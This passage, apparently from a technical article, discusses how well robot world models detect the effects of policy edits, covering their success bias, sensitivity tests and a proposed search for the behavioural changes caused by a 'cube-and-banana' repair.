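Tu and colleagues also gave the world model each policy's whole sequence of actions. In a test of a new edit, the policy would have to choose its own actions from the generated images, so errors in the images could affect later actions. *RoboWorld* (2026) works this way and reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena ranking across eight policies, using 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) likewise judges an evaluator mainly by how well it agrees with real success rates across policies, training stages or tasks. Both standards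 are sensible for choosing between policies, but meeting them does not show that a world model would detect that an edit had broken one grasp in 50.

Studies that compare versions of one policy are more relevant. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) correctly ranked eight variants of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. *RoboScape* (2025) saved a policy at regular intervals while training it on one lifting task, ran each saved version 100 times, and got results that had a correlation of 0.953 with those from an ordinary simulator. However, the early versions had barely learned the task, so the saved versions probably differed from each other much more than a policy would differ before and after a careful edit.

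World models also tend to be biased towards success, because most of their training videos show robots succeeding. In tests on two-armed tasks, *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a standard world model often showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in its world models than in reality, though it used only five real rollouts for each policy and task. The Veo simulator, by contrast, predicted success rates that were too low.

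A constant bias does little harm when comparing two versions, since it affects both equally. Invented successes are worse because they hide failures that the edit may have introduced. Tu and colleagues address this by altering recorded actions, for example by reopening the gripper partway through a lift, and rewarding the world model for predicting physically plausible results. Before this training, the model could show a cup hanging in the air after the gripper had let go. A world model with that flaw would be useless for testing the cube-and-banana repair, which is meant to stop the robot from letting go too soon.

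Testers could measure a world model's sensitivity with edits whose effects they already know. The cube-and-banana repair doubled successes with the eyeglasses but left successes for "right of the bowl" at zero, so a good world model should reproduce both results. It should also show no consistent difference between two runs of the unedited policy. Until a world model passes such tests, it is safer to use it only for choosing which starting states to try in a simulator or on a real robot.

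### A search for the cube-and-banana repair

The parts of these methods that suit robots could be combined into one search. The tester would first record inputs on many tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to the repair. They would record both the original and the repaired policy, because the repaired one reaches situations that the original seldom does. Five rollouts of each policy on all 120 RoboLab tasks would give 1,200 rollouts, or about 36,000 inputs if each rollout contains 30 decisions.

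The tester would then replay every input through both policies with the same noise, and rank the inputs by how far the actions differ and whether the gripper command flips. Taking the top 1% gives 360 inputs. Limiting how many come from any one task would keep the target task from filling the list.

Next, the tester would group these inputs by what changed and what was happening. One group might contain moments when the repaired policy keeps the gripper closed and the original opens it. Another might contain moments when the two policies move the arm in different directions before the gripper holds anything. A language model could help describe the groups, as in an audit, provided it is also given inputs where the actions hardly changed. Otherwise it may describe something common to all inputs, such as a bowl on the table.

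Each group should lead to a hypothesis that could be wrong, such as Abbas and Seraj's suspicion that the repair makes the robot persist with whatever it is holding. If they are right, the robot should drop eyeglasses less often, but it should approach objects the same way as before when its gripper is empty.

Finally, the tester would check each hypothesis in new paired rollouts, from starts not used in the search, and correct for multiple comparisons, counting every hypothesis tested, including those that failed. For the persistence hypothesis, the main measure would be how long the robot takes to let go of a wrong object.

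Some rollouts should use tasks chosen at random, regardless of their rank, because replay can miss damage. It missed the damage caused by the version of the repair that also edited the action expert.

Abbas and Seraj's results can be used to test the search. Someone who had not seen them could run the search and predict which of the 15 other tasks the repair changes most. If eyeglasses and "left of the bowl" ranked near the top, that would be good reason to trust the search on tasks nobody has tried.
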